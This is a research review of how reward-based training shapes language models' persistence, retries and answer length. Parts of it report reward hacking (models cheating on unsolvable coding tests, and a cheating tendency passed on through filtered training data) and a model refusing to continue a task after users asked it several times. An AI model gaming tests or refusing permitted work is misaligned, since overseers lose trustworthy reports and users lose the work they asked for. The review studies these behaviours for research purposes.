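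The simple calculation treats each problem separately, but what a model learns on one problem affects how it handles others. In runs just above the threshold, the model at first moved away from the checkable answer because training on other problems pushed it toward the other answer. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the reward for finding faults in computer programs at three times the break-even amount, two models called about half of the correct programs faulty.

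Developers can get the same effect by penalizing failure instead of rewarding stopping. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong answer. A model then earns more on average by stopping when its chance of success is below *λ* / (1 + *λ*). A penalty of two-thirds sets this threshold at 0.4, the same as a reward of 0.4 for stopping. If *λ* is zero, the threshold is also zero, and the model always does at least as well by answering.

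Rewarding the model for stopping also changes what it learns from success. In the eight attempts, a reward of 0.5 for stopping lowered the advantage of each success from 0.75 to 0.56. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, found a possible sign of this problem when they gave "I don't know" a larger reward on harder questions. Accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 67.1% when "I don't know" always received a reward of 0. This small difference between single runs could easily be chance. Their own method adjusts only the advantage for "I don't know".

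*TruthRL* (2025) reports that a success-or-failure reward quickly drove "I don't know" answers almost to zero. *KARL* (2026) reports that a reward of 0 for such answers and −1 for mistakes often led models to answer every question with "I don't know".

### Training tasks that never reward stopping

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay from July 2026, argues that many training tasks give no reward for stopping. The essay tries to explain why models so often reward hack, which means earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. It calls its explanations speculative and uncertain.

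The argument begins with a model that has tried every legitimate way to solve a coding problem. A person in this position could go back to whoever assigned the work. But many training tasks may have no user, real or simulated, so the model can be rewarded only if it keeps trying, never for reporting that it is stuck. After enough training, the model could learn never to stop, and as it becomes more capable, it could exploit smaller and smaller flaws in the scoring.

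Adding some tasks that reward stopping may not solve the problem. Developers might include tasks in which a file is missing and the model earns a reward for reporting this, but such problems show up early. If no task rewards a model for working through ten million tokens and then reporting that the task is impossible, it may learn that such reports earn a reward only at the start. This would resemble Eisenberger's finding that students worked harder for whichever of two experimenters had asked for more, except that the model's cue would be how long it had already worked.

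The author also suspects that training tasks from different suppliers are inconsistent about when a model should return to the user. A good human engineer might ask for clarification, warn that the request is a bad idea or deliver a slightly different solution. If each supplier rewards a different mix of these responses, the model has no general rule to learn, and its safest course is to keep working. The author admits having no direct evidence for this.

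In the calculation with eight attempts, a model that gets no reward for stopping learns to continue on a long task that some attempts solve. On an impossible task, all eight attempts score 0 whether they stop or not, so the model learns nothing from them. Any refusal to stop on impossible tasks would therefore have to come from training on tasks that the model could sometimes solve.

Flawed scoring is an exception. If one of the eight attempts at an impossible task cheats and scores 1, it has an advantage of 0.875, and the other seven have −0.125 each, including any honest reports. The essay cites evidence that honest work can fail even in carefully made collections of tasks. The research organisation Epoch found errors in about a third of the official answers to FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems. OpenAI audited part of a widely used coding test and found that 18.8% of the audited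 tasks tested for features that the instructions did not mention. Both collections were made for testing models, so we cannot infer from these figures how common the problem is in training.

Anthropic's system card reports that several users inside the company saw Mythos Preview, a recent model, call a task too difficult and refuse to continue, even after they had asked it several times. So Anthropic's training did not produce a universal rule against giving up. These reports are compatible with the essay's more modest claim that models learn to stop only in the kinds of situation where stopping was rewarded.

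### Desperation as a counterpart of frustration

In Amsel's theory, rats persist because they have learned to run while frustrated. The best candidate for something similar in a model comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back to the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity for each emotion. These patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a dose of a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the reported dose became more dangerous.

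The researchers also gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The pattern for "desperate" grew stronger after each failure, jumped when the model considered cheating and faded once the cheat had passed the tests. When the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, the model cheated more often, and when they strengthened the pattern for "calm", it cheated less. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern sometimes increased cheating without any sign of emotion in the text, so the model's words don't reliably reveal its state.

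Anthropic found similar patterns in Mythos Preview during much longer runs of failure. In one case, the model had to answer a simple question with a tool that returned no output. It made 847 attempts, trying increasingly strange ways to get information out of the machine. Activity linked to frustration peaked early, as the first dozen or so commands failed, while activity linked to desperation built up gradually. Toward the end, as the model wrote and rewrote an apology, activity linked to "sorry" increased.

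This looks a little like the second stage of Amsel's theory, in which an animal becomes frustrated when an expected reward does not come. But the pattern for "desperate" also became active when Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that it was running out of tokens, which is a threat of failure rather than a missing reward. The final stage, in which frustration starts to prompt the animal to continue, has much less support. The steering experiments measured how often the model cheated, and a model can cheat without trying for longer. In the case with 847 attempts, the model wrote comments such as "This is getting desperate" in its code, so its failures and its words may have made the pattern more active without the pattern causing more attempts.

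Another of Anthropic's examples suggests that desperation isn't necessary for persistence. Mythos Preview tried to prove an unprovable inequality. Activity linked to desperation rose as it failed, then dropped when it settled for proving a trivial special case. It still went over that approach 56 times, and the activity spiked again when it briefly doubted the approach would work.

Anthropic says that its findings do not show whether models feel anything. The emotion-related patterns in the model's activity mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text it is currently producing, and do not track a lasting mood. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acquired these patterns from the human writing it first learned to predict, before it was rewarded for solving tasks. Later training as a whole reduced activity linked to "exasperated", so it did not simply build up frustration.

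*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests how reward could still connect desperation with persistence. Developers tend to choose training tasks that a model usually fails, because those teach it the most. Many successes would then come after a long struggle, and training would strengthen the model's internal activity during that struggle, including any linked to desperation. This process closely resembles Amsel's final stage, although the essay uses it to explain cheating.

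Training can pass on a tendency even when the rewarded work shows no direct result of it. The main evidence is an experiment in which researchers told a model that it was acceptable to cheat on faulty tests, then collected its solutions to programming problems. They removed every solution that cheated and trained a model on the rest, without that instruction. The trained model still cheated far more often than before. The experiment did not measure desperation or persistence.

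It is also unclear how often models are in such a state during training. Anthropic found signs of negative emotion in 3.6% of the training environments it sampled near the end of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, mainly after repeated failures or when the model's reasoning went in circles. That is far from the constant desperation in the essay's scenario. But that figure came from a model judging the text of the attempts, and in the steering experiments desperation could affect behaviour without appearing in the text.

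## Does outcome reward make models keep trying after failure?

Outcome reward alone does not reliably make models keep trying. In a small puzzle world, it taught models when to repeat a failed method and when to switch, but only if they already switched often enough for training to reward switching. In experiments with larger models, standard training did not stop some from giving up on searches too early, and it made others repeat the same wrong answer when a user asked them to try again.

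### What training changed in the locked-chest puzzle

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues knew exactly what their models had learned before reinforcement learning began, which is rarely possible with ordinary language models. They wrote 9 million puzzle games in a language of 108 words and trained small models from scratch to predict the text. A scripted player they call the Bayesian player chose the moves. It always tried the usual tool first, such as the key on a chest. After each failure, it used the formula given earlier to calculate the probability that the chest had changed, and picked the hammer with that probability.

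This isn't the best way to play, because a player who is 57% sure that the chest has changed wins more often by always picking the hammer than by picking it 57% of the time. If one move is left and the chest has changed with probability *π*, the key works with probability 0.8(1 − *π*) and the hammer with probability *π*, so the hammer is better once *π* is above 0.8/1.8, which gives the 44% threshold. With the usual chests, the key would win 63% of the time after one failure and the hammer 21%. After two failures, the key would win 35% of the time and the hammer 57%.

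The researchers measured how each model divided its choice between the two tools after *k* failures:

*s*(*k*) = *p*(hammer) / (*p*(hammer) + *p*(key)),

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to using each tool next. They then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding them for leaving the room within a limit of four to seven moves. Afterwards, they measured the models again at the same points in the same games.

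The key works most of the time, so the models used it in most rewarded games, and training could have taught them to keep using it when they should switch. But switching at the right moment also earns a reward, so training could instead have taught them when to switch.

| Situation | Probability that the chest has changed | Choice of hammer before training | Choice of hammer after training | Better tool |
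|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of chests change, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% of chests change, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% of chests change, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Before training, the models copied the Bayesian player almost perfectly. Training then moved each of these choices toward the better tool, so the models became more likely to keep trying the key after one failure and less likely to after two. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say this made the models decisive rather than stubborn. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the original models and the best possible player.

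Outcome reward also increased persistence while reducing perseveration, which is repeating an action when it no longer helps. With the usual chests, the models' preference for a second turn of the key rose from 78% to 90%, while their preference for a pointless third turn fell from 44% to 23%.

### When the model rarely switches

The result was different when the models seldom switched to begin with. The researchers replaced many of the Bayesian player's games with games by a second scripted player, which kept turning the key until it had failed four times, too late to win within the move limit. After two failures, the players in these games switched in between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions, depending on the mix. Models that learned from the games switched about as rarely.

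When the games showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions, 21 of 30 training runs learned it, and at about 1 in 115, 10 of 30 did. At 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training cut the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Outcome reward made the models more stubborn in those 90 runs, because training kept rewarding the key and couldn't reward a move that the models hardly ever made.

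The puzzle had nine rules of this kind, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, such as a torch for a wall of ice. The model learned to switch tools on none of the rules in 138 of 210 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some of them in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one rule during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool rose by 93 percentage points.

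The model had evidently learned something more general than using a hammer on a chest, roughly to try the other tool when the usual one fails. The researchers suggest that all nine rules depend on a shared mechanism, so success on any one strengthens switching on the rest, but they have not looked inside the models. This is a simple case of a response to failure spreading from one obstacle to others. It does not require a unified goal, since each game is a separate piece of text and nothing in one room affects the next. However, the nine rules belong to the same game and all came up in training, so the spread is much narrower than from a runway to a lever.

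### Counting the groups that succeed

Runs with the same settings could end in opposite ways, and the best guide to which ones would learn was the expected number of successful groups. A successful group is a set of attempts at one problem in which at least one attempt switches at the right moment and wins. If each attempt does this with probability *q*, a group of *N* attempts succeeds with probability

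1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

Adding up these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, *D*, which the researchers could calculate before training began. The probability that a run learns to switch on most of the rules was close to

*P* = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ *D*)).

By this formula, 10 expected successful groups give about a 10% chance, 35 give about 50% and 80 give about 90%.

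Larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts because fewer groups included a win at a changed chest. A run of 102,400 attempts covers 25,600 problems in groups of 4 but only 400 in groups of 256. Since 5% of chests have changed, the first run includes about 1,280 changed chests and the second about 20. Suppose the model has a 4% chance of switching in time and winning on each attempt at a changed chest. A group of 4 then has about a 15% chance of at least one win, which gives about 193 groups with a win. A group of 256 almost always has at least one, but there are only about 20 such groups. In the experiment, the model learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 and in 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

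When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, all 10 runs with groups of 256 learned to switch. In the games with a switch in 1 of 232 decisions, no run had learned to switch at first, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much training, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, the count predicts that half of the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original amount of training. With the same training budget, one long run learned to switch in 9 of 10 tries, while eight short runs, each starting from the original model, produced at least one success in only 3 of 10.

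The earlier calculation with eight attempts shows which way one group pushes a model, and this experiment shows how many such pushes it takes to change a habit. If a model nearly always quits after two errors, training will contain few successes on the tenth try, so persistence that long may never develop. A model that already continues sometimes could become much more persistent with the same rewards.

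The figure of 35 applies only to this puzzle and this way of training. With a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, runs needed two to three times as many successful groups. But across 13 versions of the training, with 910 runs in all, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems.

The largest of these models had 85 million weights, far fewer than the models companies use as agents, and all of them could use only the language of the puzzle. The game also has no useful way to give up, because the model is still working on the obstacle whichever tool it chooses. The experiment therefore tested how models continue after failure, not whether they continue.

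The researchers also ran a preliminary test on a much larger model, OLMo-3-7B, which learned from ordinary text. After one failure, its final version switched tools 95% of the time when it weakly associated the obstacle with the usual tool, and 74% of the time when the association was strong. Later stages of training had made it switch more. But it won only 60% of games with unchanged obstacles, mostly because it wrote illegal moves, so the researchers could not use it to repeat the main experiment.

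### Giving up too early

*Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models can give up. The task is to answer questions about tiny details in large images, such as the text on a distant sign. The model may zoom in on one region after another before it answers.

Standard outcome-reward training helped at first and then stalled. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, solved 42.5% of the hard problems before training, 53.8% after ten training steps and 50.0% after 200. In the first 50 steps, 38% of its groups of attempts contained no correct answer, so the model learned nothing from them about finding the answer. Giving up or answering before the search had produced enough evidence accounted for 75% of failures for Qwen3-VL-8B and 85% for a second model, Gemma4-E4B.

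Sarch and colleagues then changed training so that, after a wrong answer, the program deleted the answer and the reasoning just before it but kept the record of earlier zooms. The program also inserted a statement, written as if by the model, that the evidence was not decisive and that it should inspect another region. The model then had to zoom again before answering. This repeated until the model answered correctly or ran out of turns. Between 18% and 29% of the attempts that had first failed ended in a correct answer. Training strengthened these attempts and weakened the early wrong answers. It also taught the model to judge whether to accept an answer or try again.

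The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Training | Hard problems solved | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 51.7% |
| Standard | 50.0% | 62.7% |
| Standard, then forced to use every turn in the test | 52.8% | 62.3% |
| Extra fresh attempts at unsolved problems | 59.4% | 68.0% |
| Continuing after wrong answers | 66.0% | 70.3% |

Gemma4-E4B also solved more hard problems with the new method (40.6%) than after standard training (27.4%). Forcing the model with standard training to use every turn made little difference, so the model had to learn how to use the extra turns as well as have them available.

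The last two rows bear on Capaldi's theory, in which reward has to follow a memory of failure. In a fresh attempt, the text contains no earlier failure when the reward arrives. In the new method, the reward arrives after a record of failed zooms in the text, and the model does better on hard problems. The new method also teaches the model when to retry and weakens wrong answers, and these extra lessons might account for the difference. But the model still solved 64.2% of hard problems without the first lesson and 65.1% without the second, compared with 59.4% for fresh attempts. The researchers did not report removing both lessons at once, which would have been a better test of whether it mattered that reward came after failure.

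The new method also changed how the model searched. Based on another AI model's review of the written record of each search, standard training reduced premature stopping by 5.5 percentage points from the original model's rate, and the new method reduced it by 19.5. Standard training increased successful changes of strategy by only 2.5 points over the original model, while the new method increased them by 46.6. Sarch and colleagues conclude that standard training does not reliably teach models to recognize and correct failure.

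That conclusion may not hold for every form of outcome reward, because the standard training also gave a bonus for solving a problem in fewer turns, which could have favoured short searches. Some of the improved model's persistence during the tests also came from an external program. After each answer, the program prompted the model to choose between accepting it and retrying, and forced another search if the model gave "retry" a probability above one half.

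Standard training can also weaken retries directly. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) points out that when an attempt ends with a wrong answer while others in its group succeed, even its successful retries receive a negative advantage. Retries were also more common in attempts that ended with a wrong answer. The negative advantage doesn't necessarily teach a model to give up, because an attempt that stopped after the error and scored 0 would receive the same one. But it can discourage retrying when the model has another way to succeed.

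For example, suppose that eight attempts at a maths problem all get an error from a calculation tool. Four retry the tool, and one of them succeeds. The other four do the calculation without it, and two succeed. The average reward is 0.375, so retrying has a total advantage of 0.625 − 3 × 0.375 = −0.5, and working without the tool has +0.5. Training would make the model less likely to retry, which is the right change if these success rates are typical.

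Sarch and colleagues leave more selective persistence to future work. Developers could try to teach it by giving a smaller reward for stopping than for success, as in the earlier calculation, but *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that this can be unreliable with standard training methods.

### Repeating the same wrong answer

Many training programs end the episode as soon as the model gives an answer, so the model can't earn a reward by trying again after a wrong one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with 3 billion weights this way on maths problems, then gave it five tries at each problem. In about 70% of the cases where all five tries were wrong, the model had given the same answer every time.

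They found a similar pattern in models that other groups had trained. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that differed from a model's earlier answers fell from 38.0% to 15.4% in one small model and from 78.0% to 65.7% in one with 32 billion weights. The size of the drop varied with the training method, but answers became less varied in all the models they compared.

They attribute the repetition to training, which concentrates probability on fewer answers. The chance that two independent answers match is at least *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. If earlier failures don't affect a model's answers and its most likely answer has probability *p*, it will give that answer on all five tries with probability *p*⁵, which is about 8% if *p* is 0.6 and about 70% if *p* is 0.93. A high probability on one answer could therefore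 produce the observed repetition without any special tendency to persist.

This is clearly perseveration, since the user has already told the model that the answer is wrong. But it is little evidence of whether the model would give up, because the test required it to answer again.

Liu and colleagues then trained the model with up to five tries per problem. After each wrong answer, it received only a message such as "try again", which gave no hint of what was wrong, and a correct answer earned less the later it came. Within five tries, the 3-billion-weight model solved 52.3% of maths problems before any reinforcement learning, 79.7% after single-try training and 88.5% after multi-try training. Training with up to ten tries was no better than training with up to five.

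The models trained with several tries also did better on their first try, so some of the improvement came from better maths rather than better use of failure. But the message seems to have helped too, because with five tries in both cases, the best performance was more than 8% higher with the message than without it. Adding a penalty for repeated answers raised the share of distinct answers from 80% to over 90% during training. Liu's team trained models with at most 7 billion weights and does not know whether larger ones would respond in the same way.

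### Repetition from copying

A model may also repeat a failed action because the action is in the text it has just read. Gumaan (2026) tested this in *Feedback That Backfires*, using six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write a faulty command before and after the command and its error message appeared in the text.

All six models were more likely to repeat a failed command when the text included a record of the failure. The average probability of choosing the failed command from four options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always wrote their most likely next token, they reproduced the failed command exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none without the record.

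To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the command. The change in the log-probability of the failed command then splits into two parts:

log *p*(error) − log *p*(none) = [log *p*(neutral) − log *p*(none)] + [log *p*(error) − log *p*(neutral)].

Here *p*(none), *p*(neutral) and *p*(error) are the probabilities that the model writes the command when there is no record of it, when it is recorded with the neutral note, and when it is recorded with the error message. The first bracket is the effect of having the command in the text, which accounted for 83% of the total, and the second is the effect of marking it as a failure. Neither more detailed error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed commands changed the result much. Recording the same failure two or three times made the model even more likely to repeat the command.

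Reward did not directly cause this repetition. Gumaan made the failed commands by altering correct ones, so the models had never earned a reward for them in these tasks, and the models' weights did not change after each failure. An agent that keeps sending the same broken command can therefore look like Skinner's pigeon without similar training. To check whether the repetition comes from having the failed command in the text, one can replace the command with a short description of what went wrong. In Gumaan's tests, this removed most of the extra tendency to repeat.

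Deleting failed steps altogether made one of the models repeat failed actions more often when it worked freely on 24 tasks. Normally, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier ones. The figure was 16% when a description replaced the failed command, although with so few tasks that difference could be chance. When the program deleted each failed step, the figure was 80%, because the model always chose its most likely next token and so made the same mistake when given the same text. Blocking exact repeats reduced them to 8%, but the model solved no more tasks. Gumaan adds that an agent prevented from repeating itself may try new commands, which could do more damage than getting stuck.

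Copying probably cannot explain all the repetition in larger models. Within each family that Gumaan tested, the larger model copied less, and two of the six models never reproduced the failed command exactly. Liu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with the earlier answers in the text both times, so the presence of those answers alone cannot explain why repetition increased. Training may have strengthened the tendency to copy, or made the model favour one answer more strongly. Copying also does not fit the 847 attempts by Mythos Preview very well, since that model kept inventing new methods.

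### Does the success rate in training affect persistence?

To test the partial-reinforcement effect directly, researchers would train models to succeed at different rates on the same kind of task, then measure how long each model keeps trying once success is impossible. No published experiment appears to have done this.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) comes close, with an experiment that made up to 10% of tool calls fail at random during training. A model with 3 billion weights coped well with failure rates up to 5%, but at 10% it learned more slowly and later solved fewer tasks. As with Hochman and Erev's students, unreliable rewards made performance worse. But the researchers tested the model with tools that always worked, so they could not see how it responded to failure. *Bench2Robust* (2026) controls the kind of failure in both training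 and testing. The model may need to keep using its method or switch to another, or no method may work. That design could measure persistence after failure, but it varies what the model must do to recover rather than how often it succeeds.

The locked-chest puzzle provides some indirect evidence. The same models learned rules that changed 5% of the time and rules that changed 30% of the time, so the first turn of the key worked on 76% of chests under the 5% rules and 56% under the 30% rules. After training and a single failure, the models preferred the key again 90% of the time under the 5% rules and 16% under the 30% rules. They gave up on the key sooner when it had worked less often, which is the opposite of the usual partial-reinforcement effect. But the hammer also worked more often under the 30% rules, so switching to it made more sense.

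A cleaner experiment would keep the share of changed chests at 5% and vary how often the key fails on normal ones. If the key always works on a normal chest, a single failure proves that the chest has changed, and an optimal player with one move left switches immediately. That player switches after two failures if the key works 80% of the time, and after four if it works half the time. Models that learned to play well would then show a partial-reinforcement effect for the reason the discrimination account gives, which is that a change is harder to notice when failures are common. To test Capaldi's theory, an experiment could give two models the same overall success rate but let one succeed mostly after long runs of failure and the other mostly after short ones.

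## Does long effort carry over to other tasks?

Models trained to reason at length about maths often write longer answers to science and logic questions too, and to maths questions they could already solve. This resembles learned industriousness, but long answers also carry over to other tasks when a model learns them only by imitation, without any reward. Technical details of the training program can also change answer length even when the rewards stay the same.

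### Length as a measure of effort

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and may try the problem several times and check each attempt. The number of tokens it writes is the closest measure of its effort. If training works like learned industriousness, a model rewarded for long work should keep working beyond the length it practised, on subjects it did not practise, and even on questions that need little work. The last prediction goes slightly beyond Eisenberger's, since even an industrious animal saves energy where it can, whereas a reward based only on the outcome gives a model no reason to save tokens.

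Length is an imperfect measure of effort, because answers can get longer without any more work on the problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained chat models with rewards from a second network that judged each reply. Such networks tend to favour long replies. On one set of test prompts, the average reply of a model with 8 billion weights grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. When the researchers trained the same model with a reward that favoured shorter replies, it scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the higher score evidently did not require longer replies.

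Phrases that sound like second thoughts are not a reliable sign of effort either. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "wait" and "let's try again" before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the same model after reinforcement learning, reflected on its work more often, but the extra reflection did not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

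### Working past the training limit

Training programs limit how many tokens an attempt may use and cut off any that reaches the limit. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model can learn to make good use of more tokens than the limit allowed. One task was Countdown, a game of combining a set of numbers into an equation that equals a target. Their model, Llama3.2-3B, was better at checking an equation than at finding one.

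One proposed explanation for why answers get longer is that training on wrong answers makes the model less likely to stop. Every finished response closes with a token that marks the end. When the answer is wrong, training makes every token in the response less likely, including that one. Probabilities must add up to 1, so something else becomes more likely at the same point, such as "Wait" and another attempt. Suppose that after a wrong equation a model stops 90% of the time and tries again 10% of the time. If training lowers the chance of stopping to 80%, the chance of trying again doubles to 20%. Some of the longer responses then reach a right answer, and training reinforces the extra attempts directly.

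To test this, Setlur's team compared ordinary training with a version that ignored all negative advantages, so the model learned only from its successes. In Countdown, the model trained this way levelled off in both attempts per response and response length, and it performed worse than with ordinary training.

This is hard to explain by learned industriousness, in which effort grows because reward follows it. The model that learned only from success was also rewarded whenever a long effort worked, but its efforts stopped growing. Efforts kept growing when training penalized stopping at a wrong answer. But the comparison is not a pure test of Eisenberger's theory, because the training rewarded short successes as well as long ones, whereas his experiments required high effort for each reward.

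The effect also depended on the model's ability to check its work. Training makes stopping more likely after right answers and less likely after wrong ones, so if a model cannot tell them apart, training both strengthens and weakens its tendency to stop. If a model checks perfectly and each attempt fails with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* at 0.8, the model finds a right answer within five attempts 67% of the time and within ten attempts 89% of the time. But Llama3.2-3B was poor at checking multiplications of large numbers, and giving it 16 times as many tokens improved its accuracy on them by no more than 2%. After the researchers trained it on worked multiplications that included checks, reinforcement learning made its answers longer and extra tokens helped.

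They then trained another model, Qwen3-1.7B, first on easy maths problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with a limit of 16,000. Its accuracy on AIME 2025, a maths competition for American high-school students, kept improving as they raised the limit in testing to 32,000 tokens, twice the highest limit in training. Most other open models they tested gained almost nothing between 16,000 and 32,000.

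A tight token limit during training had the opposite effect. When the limit was 4,000 tokens, attempts that needed more counted as failures, and the model learned to stop early. Raising its limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in testing brought no improvement. Training on hard problems with a limit of 8,000 also produced short answers. Even the more successful models eventually repeated passages they had already written, which is perseveration rather than useful effort.

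Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), who include three of the same researchers, emphasized this problem more in *Reasoning Cache*. They argue that a training limit teaches a model to finish near that limit, because only attempts that end within it can earn a reward. A model that continues past the limit has to work from longer texts than it saw in training, and often becomes repetitive. According to Wu, Qu and colleagues, earlier methods such as e3 improve results up to about three or four times the training limit, but little beyond that.

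As evidence, they show that almost all responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 ended within 16,000 tokens, which they believe was roughly its training limit. But they had to estimate that limit, partly from where the model stops. The 4,000-token experiment in e3 supports their argument better, because there the researchers set the limit themselves.

In their solution, the model works on a problem for up to 16,000 tokens and writes a short summary. An outside program then deletes the working and prompts the model to continue from the summary. After 12 rounds, accuracy on problems from HMMT, another maths competition, rose from 39.8% to 56.7% without further training, and to 66.3% after the researchers had trained the model to work from summaries. The model could therefore benefit from far more work than it did on its own, but the program controlled whether it continued, much as in the visual-search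 experiments.

The two papers are compatible. Failures that end well before the limit train a model to work longer, while attempts that the limit cuts off train it to finish sooner. Which effect is stronger depends on how the limit compares with the length the problems need.

### Long answers in other subjects

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how far reinforcement learning transfers beyond its training subject. Most studies measure accuracy, but *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also measured answer length. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems.

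| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 1,291 → 535 | 656 → 716 | 622 → 635 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 794 → 1,124 | 739 → 966 | 469 → 819 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 673 → 1,277 | 530 → 567 | 531 → 536 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 365 → 526 | 199 → 435 | 494 → 201 |

All three models wrote longer answers to science questions, but logic answers hardly changed in two of them, and programming answers shrank by more than half in the largest. The first model's answers grew in all three new subjects, but its maths answers became less than half as long, so it could not have been carrying over longer work from maths. The largest model wrote 75% more on science questions without getting any more of them right.

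Imitation had a much larger effect. LIMO is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained to copy 817 long solutions to maths problems, without any reward. The training lengthened its science answers from 443 to 3,990 tokens and its logic answers from 414 to 2,303, and made both more accurate. Its programming answers hardly lengthened.

Zhou and colleagues also compared two models trained on the same questions, mostly in maths. One learned to imitate long solutions, and the other learned from short versions rewritten by GPT-4o. On logic questions, the first wrote an average of 3,854 tokens and the second 208. The length of the examples was enough to change how much the models wrote in another subject. Eisenberger's theory requires effort to be followed by reward, so the carryover of long answers is not by itself evidence for it. Reward may still add to the effect in models trained by both imitation and reinforcement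 learning.

The training subject also affects what carries over. *X-Reasoner* (2025) reports that models trained on maths wrote longer answers across the paper's tests and improved on medical questions, while training on medical questions did not consistently improve maths. Maths problems usually need longer answers than medical ones, so this result resembles Eisenberger's contrast between training on hard and easy tasks. Another explanation could be that maths teaches more widely useful methods.

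Reinforcement learning lengthens answers in some subjects and shortens them in others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), researchers trained models on one subject at a time, with 3,000 examples of each. Answers grew in maths and science, shrank in programming, logic and questions about tables, and stayed about the same length in a simulation task. When one model trained on all the subjects together, its answers about tables stayed short, but its logic answers first grew and then shrank. The researchers suggest that learning from the other subjects influenced the length of the logic answers. The models seem to learn what length works in each subject, with some spillover between subjects. If outcome reward taught a general willingness to work, we would expect longer answers in all of them.

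### Long answers to easy questions

The best evidence of spillover comes from questions that a model can already solve. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, collected maths questions that their model answered correctly on every attempt before reinforcement learning. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a question succeeds, so these questions could not directly train the model to write longer answers. But its answers to them still grew longer during training, as did its answers to similar questions outside the training set.

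Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a check or a new attempt, became more common on both easy and hard questions, with a larger increase on hard ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model learns from hard questions to hesitate and check, and then does so on easy questions too. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to Eisenberger's finding that schoolchildren's extra effort carried over from spelling to maths.

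The parallel has the same weakness as transfer between subjects, because training the model to imitate worked solutions also lengthened its answers to easy questions. Something other than reward on the easy questions must have caused the change, but it need not have been reward for hard work. Training one model on only easy questions and another on a mixture of easy and hard ones would be a more direct test.

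Reinforcement learning can also lengthen answers to easy problems while shortening answers to hard ones, which a general increase in effort would not explain. When Li, Lou and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model standard training, its answers to the relatively easy MATH500 problems grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, its answers shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens and accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%.

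### How training programs weigh tokens

Some of the growth in length may come from how GRPO averages over the tokens of each response. This averaging weakens the penalty for long failures and gives each token of a short success a larger boost than each token of a long one. Over time, right answers should become shorter and wrong answers longer, even if the extra tokens don't help.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a corrected method, Dr. GRPO, which gives each token the same weight however long the response is and stops dividing advantages by the spread of the group's scores. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. With eight attempts at a question, the spread is 0.33 if one succeeds, so the division multiplies advantages by about 3. If four succeed, the spread is 0.5 and the advantages are multiplied by 2.

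They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths problems using both methods. With either method, answers grew longer as the model earned more reward. With standard GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. The corrected method did not produce this late growth, and its wrong answers in the tests were much shorter. The averaging therefore explains much of the growth, particularly the late growth and the long wrong answers, but not all of it.

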